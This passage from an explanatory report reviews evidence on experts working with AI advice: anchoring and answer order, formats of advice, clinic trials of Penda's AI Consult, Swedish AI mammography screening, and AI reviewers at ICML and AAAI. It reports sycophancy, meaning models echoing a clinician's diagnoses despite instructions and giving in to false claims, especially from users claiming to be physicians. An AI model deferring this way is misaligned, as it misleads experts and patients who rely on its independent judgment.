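General practitioners (GPs) showed a similar reluctance in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2015), a trial in which 297 of them diagnosed nine simulated patients. Some saw a list of possible diagnoses before they began gathering information, which improved their accuracy by 6 percentage points. Others gave a diagnosis first and then saw which alternatives they could not yet rule out, but they did not do significantly better than GPs without support. An early list can change which questions a doctor asks, while a doctor who sees the list late has to reconsider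 a diagnosis she has already settled on. But the two estimates overlap, so the trial does not prove that early support is better than late support.

### How the model anchors on the expert

When the expert answers first and the model sees that answer, the model anchors on the expert's view. Everett and colleagues noticed overlap between the model's and clinicians' answers in this trial's transcripts and checked 58 cases, 29 from each group. As noted earlier, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

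The model had explicit instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's input, but they did not work. The model listed five diagnoses, so a list that included all three of the clinician's had room for only two others. The clinician may also take the overlap as confirmation, even though it arises partly because the model had seen the clinician's diagnoses. This may be one reason why the model-second group did slightly worse.

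The researchers decided on this check after the trial, and the sample covers only two of the six cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap is large, and other research gives reason to expect it. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models to work out a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether they fitted. The models tended to propose sequences that would confirm their current guess, as people do. Telling them to look for counterexamples raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%. A model that starts from the doctor's diagnosis may likewise look for reasons to agree with it.

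The model can also give way in the discussion afterwards. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on 500 medical questions, each paired with a plausible false claim. The models endorsed the claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question, and gave in 7.0% of the time when the user raised it as a challenge to a correct answer. These rates measure slightly different failures, and one model stayed below 1% in both situations. In the challenges, the odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson, so experts who want a second opinion are more likely than laypeople to talk the model out of a correct one.

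Sometimes the model should give way to a doctor's objection. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one physician objected that a patient described as feverish had a temperature of only 99.6 °F, and the model rightly agreed at once and thanked him. But models also agree with some objections that are wrong, so a doctor should not treat the model's agreement as evidence that the objection is correct.

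### Letting both commit before they compare

The remedy is to carry the audit's rule into daily work, so that the expert and the model commit to their answers before either sees the other's. In practice:

1. The expert records an answer, the main reasons for it and a level of confidence.
2. The software sends the model the case without any of this and stores the reply.
3. The expert sees both answers, with the differences marked.
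4. The model may now read the expert's answer and criticise it, and the two may discuss the case.
5. The expert records a final answer. The software keeps both original answers, whatever came up in the discussion.

The trial's model-second arrangement fell short at step 2 because the case and the clinician's answers went into the same conversation. Withholding the expert's answer from the model is safer than asking the model to disregard it. If the patient's notes already include the expert's view, the software has to remove it before sending the notes.

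*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that hides the model's answer until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence behind it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the model or make people cling to a wrong first estimate.

That is the main objection, and the evidence partly supports it. The radiologists who judged first kept 95% of their disagreements with the system, and the kidney doctors rejected about half of the corrections they should have accepted. In the previous section's terms, judging first lowers *b*, the chance of following wrong advice, but probably also lowers *a*, the chance of accepting a good correction. This may be a reasonable trade-off when the expert and the model are about equally good. When the model is much better, judging first may cause more errors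 than it prevents, and showing the model's answer first becomes easier to defend.

Even then, the expert should answer first in at least a random sample of cases, because an audit needs those answers.

Having the expert judge first also fits how some doctors already work. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), trainee general practitioners in Germany typically described forming their own view and then using a model to check or challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Patients may prefer this order too. In the first of two experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), participants said unprompted that they wanted the physician to form an assessment before receiving AI support. They also trusted the consultation less when the AI offered a diagnosis than when it only described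 findings.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

The form of the advice can matter as much as its timing. A model can recommend an answer, criticise the expert's answer, supply evidence without a verdict, give a confidence level or raise a graded alert.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these on one task. Paid online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. A separate AI system searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of raters. They concentrated on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time.

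| What raters saw | When the AI verdict was right | When the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% correct | 62% correct |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79%) | No clear change (64%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
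| Two opposing cases, each with its own verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

The AI's full argument with its verdict was the most helpful format when the AI was right but among the most harmful when it was wrong, so it brought no clear overall gain. Only search results with quotations improved accuracy overall. An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also found that people checking facts relied too much on a model's explanations when those explanations were wrong.

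Whether a model should give a verdict or only show quotations depends on how often it is right. Jain and colleagues chose sentences on which the AI did worse than people, so following it was especially likely to cause errors. Suppose that a full argument adds 15 points to a rater's accuracy when the AI is right and takes away 20 when it is wrong, while quotations add 8 points when it is right and change nothing otherwise. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the argument adds 1 point on average and the quotations about 5. If it is right 90% of the time, the argument adds 11.5 points and the quotations about 7. The loss of 20 points is invented, and the effects might differ for experts.

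What helps also depends on the person. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment after raters had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped. Showing evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together now made raters less accurate than having no help. Specialists may resemble these practised raters more than they resemble beginners, although none of the participants were chosen for their skill at checking facts.

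### Checking an answer one has already seen

Evidence seems to affect people differently when they already know the verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people judging a model's answers to questions outside their knowledge. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right, and it was in fact right on three questions out of four.

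In the larger of two studies, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up to test its answer. The list did not help, as participants who got it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. Both groups could have done as well by agreeing with GPT-4 every time. Their research also made them more confident in its answers, even when those answers were wrong.

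A link to the sources under a recommendation may therefore give less protection than it appears to. The raters who benefited from evidence in the fact-checking experiment had not seen a verdict, whereas the freelancers had read a verdict and an argument for it before they began. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Experts also bring knowledge that these participants lacked. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an older, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not.

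Showing people arguments for both sides had mixed results. In the other study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed four questions with a chatbot, and half first read its arguments for each of the two possible answers. Those who had read both moved less towards the model's preferred answer and did better when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% compared with 69%), and the benefit when the model was wrong came from an unplanned analysis.

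Showing a short list of candidate answers is a milder version of the same idea. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed online participants the two answers GPT-5-mini considered most likely, with brief explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. Participants' accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own accuracy. It rose by 17 points where the model's main answer was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Participants gained mostly by adopting right answers, and the second option did little to help them catch wrong ones.

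### Confidence, critiques and alerts

A confidence score should help experts judge when to be careful, but it did not do so in the fact-checking experiment. Jain and colleagues ran their system 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence score, which matched its accuracy fairly well. Raters therefore saw low scores on the 280 difficult sentences, with a warning that the verdict might be wrong. They still relied too much on verdicts shown with a confidence score.

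Other models' confidence scores are less informative. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so people could not use it to tell which questions they should decide themselves. Before showing a model's confidence to anyone, a hospital should check on its own cases that the model is right more often when its confidence is higher.

Unlike the other formats, a critique requires the model to read the expert's answer, so the model should commit to its own answer first. The results of Jhaveri and colleagues suggest explicitly asking the model for findings that contradict the diagnosis. The drawback is that the model may object needlessly to sound work, as it did in the news-sorting experiment.

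A graded alert, like the one in the Kenyan clinics, suits busy work where nobody has time to read a full opinion on every case. But a colour doesn't show how close the call was, and the red flags on the X-rays show how strongly a cut-off can affect people.

### The choices side by side

The lower half of this table is less certain for experts, because most of the evidence on what the model should show comes from studies of online workers, while most of the evidence on who should judge first comes from studies of doctors and veterinary radiologists.

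| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | Highest assisted score in the trial by Everett and colleagues; can widen the search before the expert settles on an answer | Experts anchor on wrong advice; no record of their unaided judgment |
| Expert first, and the model sees the answer | Preserves the expert's first judgment; the model can respond to it directly | The model echoes the expert, so agreement means little |
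| Both commit separately, then compare | Agreement and disagreement are both informative; supplies the data for an audit | Experts may cling to their first answer; needs purpose-built software |
| Recommendation with reasoning | Most helpful when the model is right | Most misleading when it is wrong |
| Short list of candidates | Passes on right answers the expert had not considered | Does little to expose the model's errors |
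| Arguments for both sides | May weaken the pull of a wrong answer | No clear overall gain; people may ignore them |
| Evidence without a verdict | Helped novices without misleading them | Takes time to read; benefit disappeared with practice |
| Critique of the expert's answer | Directs attention to findings that do not fit | Can find fault with sound work; must follow the model's own blind answer |
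| Stated confidence | Could show when to look harder, if it tracks accuracy | Did not prevent over-reliance, even when it was low |
| Graded alert | Few interruptions; practical for every case in a busy clinic | Hides borderline calls; silence may pass for approval |

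## Testing the arrangement in clinics and screening programmes

Most of the trials described so far used written cases with known answers. In a real clinic, many patients get better whatever the doctor does, and a busy clinician may click past a warning. Penda Health has taken part in two studies that compared clinicians treating real patients with and without its alert tool, AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool kept better records in both, but neither study showed a clear benefit to patients.

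### How AI Consult checks a visit

AI Consult reads the patient's record as the clinician writes it and shows the green, yellow and red signals described earlier. Korom and colleagues explain that for each check, the software sends the model the notes so far, a description of Penda's clinics, a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of problems that warrant each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. In one visit, a red alert led the clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

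After a red alert, the clinician may leave the plan as it is. If she changes it, the software checks again. Penda tracks the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check was still red. A high rate can mean that clinicians disagree with the alerts, click without reading them, or never received them. Early in the rollout, the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to rework it to bring the average response time under three seconds.

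The software ran the same checks on the work of clinicians without the tool but hid the results from them. This "shadow mode" let Penda see how often the model would have flagged problems in unaided work.

### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who worked for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared 39,849 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

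The raters found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). These reductions are relative, and the starting error rates were high. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

Both results come from the last seven weeks. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and could have been due to chance. At the start, about 35% to 40% of visits were left in red in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates with a comparison to their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The 13%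 reduction in treatment errors therefore came from the tool and a management campaign together, and a hospital that only installs the software would probably see a smaller reduction.

The raters judged the notes and never saw the patients. Notes were longer with the tool, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. If two clinicians both listened to a child's chest but only one, prompted by the tool, wrote it down, the raters would have scored that one higher. The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was only modestly better than chance (kappa 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Such disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one, but it makes the size of the effect less certain.

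Penda also telephoned patients eight days after the visit. In the group with the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no usable answer.

The study's safety reports included two deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without the tool. The hidden checks had produced several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool. The model had recommended oxygen, but red alerts were not yet displaying reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the advice.

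### The randomised trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues began four days after that study ended. Its main advantages were a patient outcome chosen in advance, nearly complete follow-up and funding from the Gates Foundation rather than OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). Each patient's group depended on which officer they saw. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis covered 9,347.

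The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event, and a third settled any disagreements. Clinicians knew whether they had the tool, but the patients, callers and physicians judging the outcome did not.

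Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, so the adjusted result points towards benefit, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

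The likeliest reason is that the two groups worked in different mixtures of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, the group with more patients there will have more failures whether or not the tool works. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

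| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures were common. The adjusted analysis largely avoids this by comparing clinicians in the same clinic. It also gives less weight to a single busy clinician with many failures. Agweyu and colleagues report how many patients each clinic contributed but not how many failures each had, so this explanation is an inference.

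The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit, because its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The raw figures are just as inconclusive, with an odds ratio of about 1.08 and an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.4 from a simple calculation that ignores clustering.

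The NPR story on the trial describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio and could mislead readers, because more patients in the tool group had a treatment failure. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average.

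### Notes, alerts and prescriptions

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes written with the tool were rated higher on all three measures: appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), appropriate treatment plan (1.71) and completeness (1.68). The ratios compare the odds of a higher rating on a five-point scale, so 1.74 does not mean clinicians made 74% more correct diagnoses.

Some of this improvement may come from the model's own writing. Clinicians could copy the software's suggestions into the record, and a copied sentence about follow-up can raise a treatment plan's rating without changing what happens to the patient.

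The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, and at the end of the 2025 study 35% of visits with the tool still began with a red signal. If the same rates held across the network, more than 5,000 visits a year would involve a red alert with at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate advice.

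The review covered only alerts the model raised, so it did not examine errors the model missed. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being useful. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer whose patient had the heart problem, told NPR that the recommendations help her about half the time and are rarely wrong.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%. Since clinicians rejected the advice entirely in fewer than a quarter of cases, the panel must also have objected to many decisions to follow it only partly.

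The tool did not clearly change what clinicians prescribed. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, 76% got an antibiotic with the tool and 79% without it. Incorrect malaria treatment was about equally common in both groups, but only 59 patients received malaria drugs, so the trial had little ability to detect a difference. Diagnoses of high blood pressure and of malnutrition in children did not differ significantly either.

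Antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, probably because clinicians chose cheaper antibiotics. That difference is larger than the model's cost of four cents per patient, but the comparison leaves out the cost of building the software and supporting its users. The researchers added this analysis after the trial.

### Why better notes did not bring better outcomes

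One explanation is that most primary care patients recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions clear up without much treatment. The quality-improvement study supports this, since its raters found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the call still felt unwell eight days later. Most of those errors therefore had no effect that a phone call could detect, so preventing them could not have changed the result much.

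The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but few medical interventions halve the failure rate. By a rough calculation from their assumptions, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of producing a significant result if the true fall was from 2% to 1.5%. Raising that chance to the usual 80% would take about 32,000 patients. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial is evidence against a very large effect, since the adjusted interval excludes a halving of the odds.

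Clinicians also left much of the advice unused, which probably reduced any possible benefit. The trial offered no incentives to follow alerts, whereas the earlier study coached clinicians to act on them. But coaching did not clearly improve outcomes there either, and that study was also too small to settle the question. Comparing patients whose clinicians followed the alerts with those whose clinicians did not would not help much, because clinicians may ignore alerts when the patient looks well.

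The short follow-up is a less convincing explanation for the lack of measured benefit, at least for chronic disease. Treating high blood pressure prevents harm over years, which a 14-day trial would miss, but that benefit can only come later if clinicians diagnose and treat more people now. With the tool, clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible patients and started treatment in 17% of those newly diagnosed. Without it, the figures were 5.5% and 24%. The results for diabetes were similar. Clinicians tested only about 5% of patients classed as at risk when they had the tool, compared with about 6% when they did not.

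GPT-4o was already an old model when the results came out. A newer one might do better by catching errors that GPT-4o missed or by explaining its advice more persuasively. But bad advice does not seem to have been the main problem, since the panel approved of about 92% of the red alerts. A newer model would also have to answer quickly, because clinicians stop waiting for slow advice.

The control group may also have been unusually good. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback, and some had used the on-request version of the tool in 2024. In the earlier study, the share of visits with the tool that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned from the alerts. Any who were then assigned to work without the tool could have kept what they had learned.

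Patient outcomes can make better care look worse. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may seek care again. The trial counted return visits for unresolved symptoms as failures, so a tool that reduced unnecessary prescribing could have increased the number of failures.

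Of these explanations, mild illness and the small number of failures have the best support, though ignored advice probably contributes too. It is therefore unclear whether AI Consult helps patients a little or not at all. It does improve notes, but a clinic should not assume that better notes will lead to better health.

### A second reader in Swedish breast screening

An effect is easier to show in breast screening because the task is narrow and a biopsy can establish whether a woman has cancer. The final results of MASAI, the Swedish trial of a specialised detector mentioned earlier, are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

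Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read the higher-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas. The software therefore replaced much of the second human reading, but a radiologist still looked at every examination. The trial cannot separate the effects of the sorting from those of the marks.

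The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening found 29% more cancers.

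The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 76 more cancers with AI support than without it (about 338 compared with 262). There were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have turned up later, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused trouble. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, so earlier treatment may well help some of these women, but the trial did not test whether fewer of them die.

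### Two similar intervals and two different conclusions

The Swedish result sounds far more positive than the Kenyan one, but the two are surprisingly similar statistically:

| | AI Consult trial | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 9,347 | 105,915 |
| Main outcome | Treatment failure within 14 days | Interval cancer |
| Events with AI and without it | 102 and 94 | 82 and 93 |
| Estimated ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), adjusted odds ratio | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
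| What the researchers set out to show | That the tool reduces failures | That AI support is at most 20% worse |

Neither trial showed that AI reduced its main outcome. MASAI still succeeded because it was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether AI support would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit set in advance. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase.

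The adjusted interval in the Kenyan trial ends at 8%, so the trial would have passed a similar 20% limit. But Agweyu and colleagues had not set a limit beforehand, and one chosen after seeing the data proves little. They rightly warn against treating the absence of a difference as proof that the tool is equally safe.

Non-inferiority would also have been less useful to Penda. In MASAI, AI support saved time for radiologists, who are scarce, so a result that was no worse was enough to make it attractive. AI Consult adds a check to a visit that a clinician still has to carry out in full, so it has to improve care to be worth having. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it in the quality-improvement study, and 11 minutes in both groups in the later trial.

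### Certified software that saved time

Diagnostic software can also save time without improving accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model system whose CE mark allows its sale for medical use in the European Union. Unlike the other trials in this section, ALLIANCE used written cases. The researchers gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three cases of rare inflammatory disease. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

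Physicians using the software named the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for those using their normal resources. The software alone also scored 33.3%. Physicians took an average of 94 seconds per case with the software and 206 seconds without it.

According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians also answered each case before getting any help. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional tools. In a simple before-and-after test, the 11-point gain would have appeared to come from the software, although ordinary searching produced just as large a gain.

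ALLIANCE was small, and its results are compatible with a real difference of 10 points in either direction. Physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 49.2% of cases with the software and 39.2% without it, which could be a useful gain or chance. More worryingly, physicians using the software were on average 57% confident in their diagnoses but right only a third of the time. Physicians with conventional tools were overconfident too, so the software did not create the problem, but faster answers leave less time to notice a mistake.

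### What to fix before a trial starts

A hospital planning its own trial should write down the following before it sees any results:

- The comparison. Clinicians without the tool should keep their usual references and search engines. If whole clinicians are assigned to one group or the other, the hospital should balance the groups within each clinic and watch patient numbers during the trial, because busy clinicians can upset the balance.
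- The question and the size. The hospital should state the smallest benefit that would justify using the tool, or the largest loss it would accept in exchange for saved work, and calculate the number of patients from that. If the number is out of reach, it can study a group of patients in whom serious outcomes are more common.
- The outcome. It should reflect the patient's health, with a follow-up long enough for the condition. Return visits need separate reasons, so that a patient seeking an unnecessary antibiotic does not count as a medical failure.
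- The evidence of better decisions. Blinded raters should judge prescriptions, tests and referrals as well as notes, and the software should record which text the clinician copied from the model.
- The tool. The model version, instructions and alert thresholds should stay fixed. If the supplier withdraws the model halfway through, the analysis plan should already say how to treat the patients seen afterwards.
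- The support. Coaching and incentives should match what the hospital can keep up after the trial, and the software should log whether each alert appeared on the screen and what the clinician did next.
- The hidden checks. Running the model silently in the control group shows which errors it would have flagged. The hospital should decide in advance who reviews these alerts and when someone must step in, because a silent alert may concern a patient in immediate danger.
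- The main analysis. The plan should name one adjusted result as decisive, require the raw figures beside it and give failures for each clinic, so that readers can see why the two differ.
- The limit on harm. An independent board should know in advance what pattern of injuries or bad advice would pause the trial.

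## Adding an AI reviewer to scientific peer review

Reviewers' reports are second opinions for the editor or conference chair who decides whether to publish a paper. A language model can contribute to peer review before the authors submit the paper, alongside the human reviewers, or after a reviewer has written a report.

Most of the evidence comes from AI conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. These conferences have good reason to experiment because submissions have risen sharply. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

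Peer review has no equivalent of a biopsy to establish which papers a conference should have accepted, so most studies ask authors and reviewers what they thought of the AI's comments. Fewer studies recorded what people did in response, but those are more informative.

### Before submission

Authors can get a second opinion from an AI model while they still have time to fix the paper. In January 2026, ICML offered its authors Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on Gemini models. The tool split each paper into sections, commented on each one and put a summary at the top. Authors received the comments in about 30 minutes on average, and reviewers and chairs could not see them. The programme followed an earlier one at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, calls the STOC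 programme a success but gives no figures for it.

At ICML the tool commented on about 4,500 papers, and the organisers received 869 replies to a follow-up survey. Some 73% of respondents found the comments mostly or very helpful, and 92% would use the tool again. Among authors with theoretical papers, 35% said it had found a significant gap that took them more than an hour to fix. Among authors with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments.

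That is fewer than one reply for every five papers, and authors who thought the tool useless had little reason to answer. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the papers fared better in review. The answers about gaps and experiments are still stronger evidence than the satisfaction scores, because authors are unlikely to run a new experiment just before a deadline in response to a comment they think is wrong.

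Giving authors a model's comments is probably the safest way to add AI to peer review, because authors know the paper well enough to reject a bad comment and the comments play no part in the decision. If the practice spreads, though, AI reviewers may have less to contribute later on, because authors will already have fixed many of the errors a model can find. A larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that only a human would notice.

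### Beside the human reviews

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI, a large general AI conference, gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first round. The AI review was clearly labelled, gave no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewer. Authors whose papers passed the first round could reply to it as well as to the human reviews. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), humans made all the decisions, and senior committee members were responsible for removing harmful content.

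OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reviews in stages. Software first made a text version of each PDF, because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. The model then carried out five targeted checks, each with its own instructions and with the results of the earlier checks in view:

1. Story: does the paper address a real gap, and does the evidence support its main claim?
2. Presentation: could a researcher in the field follow it easily?
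3. Evaluations: are the comparisons, data and statistics good enough? The model could run Python code to find out.
4. Correctness: do the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables hold up? It could run code here too.
5. Significance: how does the paper compare with closely related work? The model had a web search tool for this, with instructions to use only published work.

GPT-5 combined its findings in a draft, checked the draft against the paper for mistakes and unsupported claims, and revised it. The reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under a dollar per paper.

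The team checked the output twice. It looked at results from the first 30% of papers before processing the rest. At the end, a second OpenAI model screened the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, clues to the authors' identity and missing sections, and the team read the reviews it flagged. The second model was not given the papers, so this check could not catch scientific mistakes. The main safeguard against those was the self-critique, but a model that has misread a proof once may well misread it again.

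The stages improved the reviews. When the team planted errors in published papers, the full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. In a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, every cited work existed, and the only mistake found was one wrong conference or journal name.

### What the AAAI survey measured

The organisers asked authors, reviewers and chairs to rate individual reviews and received 5,834 completed questionnaires. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gaps were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). AI reviews scored worse on the other three criteria, as respondents thought they overemphasised minor issues more (0.38), made more technical errors (0.22) and gave slightly more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

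Reviewers and chairs also answered some questions about the AI reviews alone:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points that a human would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

The first two rows suggest complementarity, although they record impressions, not error counts. The third is hard to reconcile with the first. If nearly half of these reviews raised something a human would have struggled to find, one would expect more than one in seven to change somebody's mind. Perhaps many of the points were minor, which would fit the complaint about emphasis. Some reviewers may also have already formed a view and been slow to revise it, like the radiologists who judged before seeing the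 software's results. The most common criticism in written comments was that the AI reviews assessed novelty and importance poorly.

Self-selection is a serious problem here. Only 2,009 questionnaires concerned AI reviews, although there were almost 23,000 such reviews, and 58% of respondents said they had expected AI reviews to be useful before the pilot began. Authors also filled in 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. An author who has just read a hostile report is likely to judge it more harshly than a fellow reviewer would, so the overall gaps between ratings of AI and human reviews partly reflect differences between authors and reviewers. Biswas and colleagues also analysed the groups separately and found that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did. One reason may be that the AI reviews came without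 a score, which could make their criticism easier for authors to forgive.

Even a representative survey would show only that people liked the reviews, and people can like a review for bad reasons, such as its length. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. Several respondents complained about the length of the AAAI reviews, but that length may still have raised the reviews' score for thoroughness.

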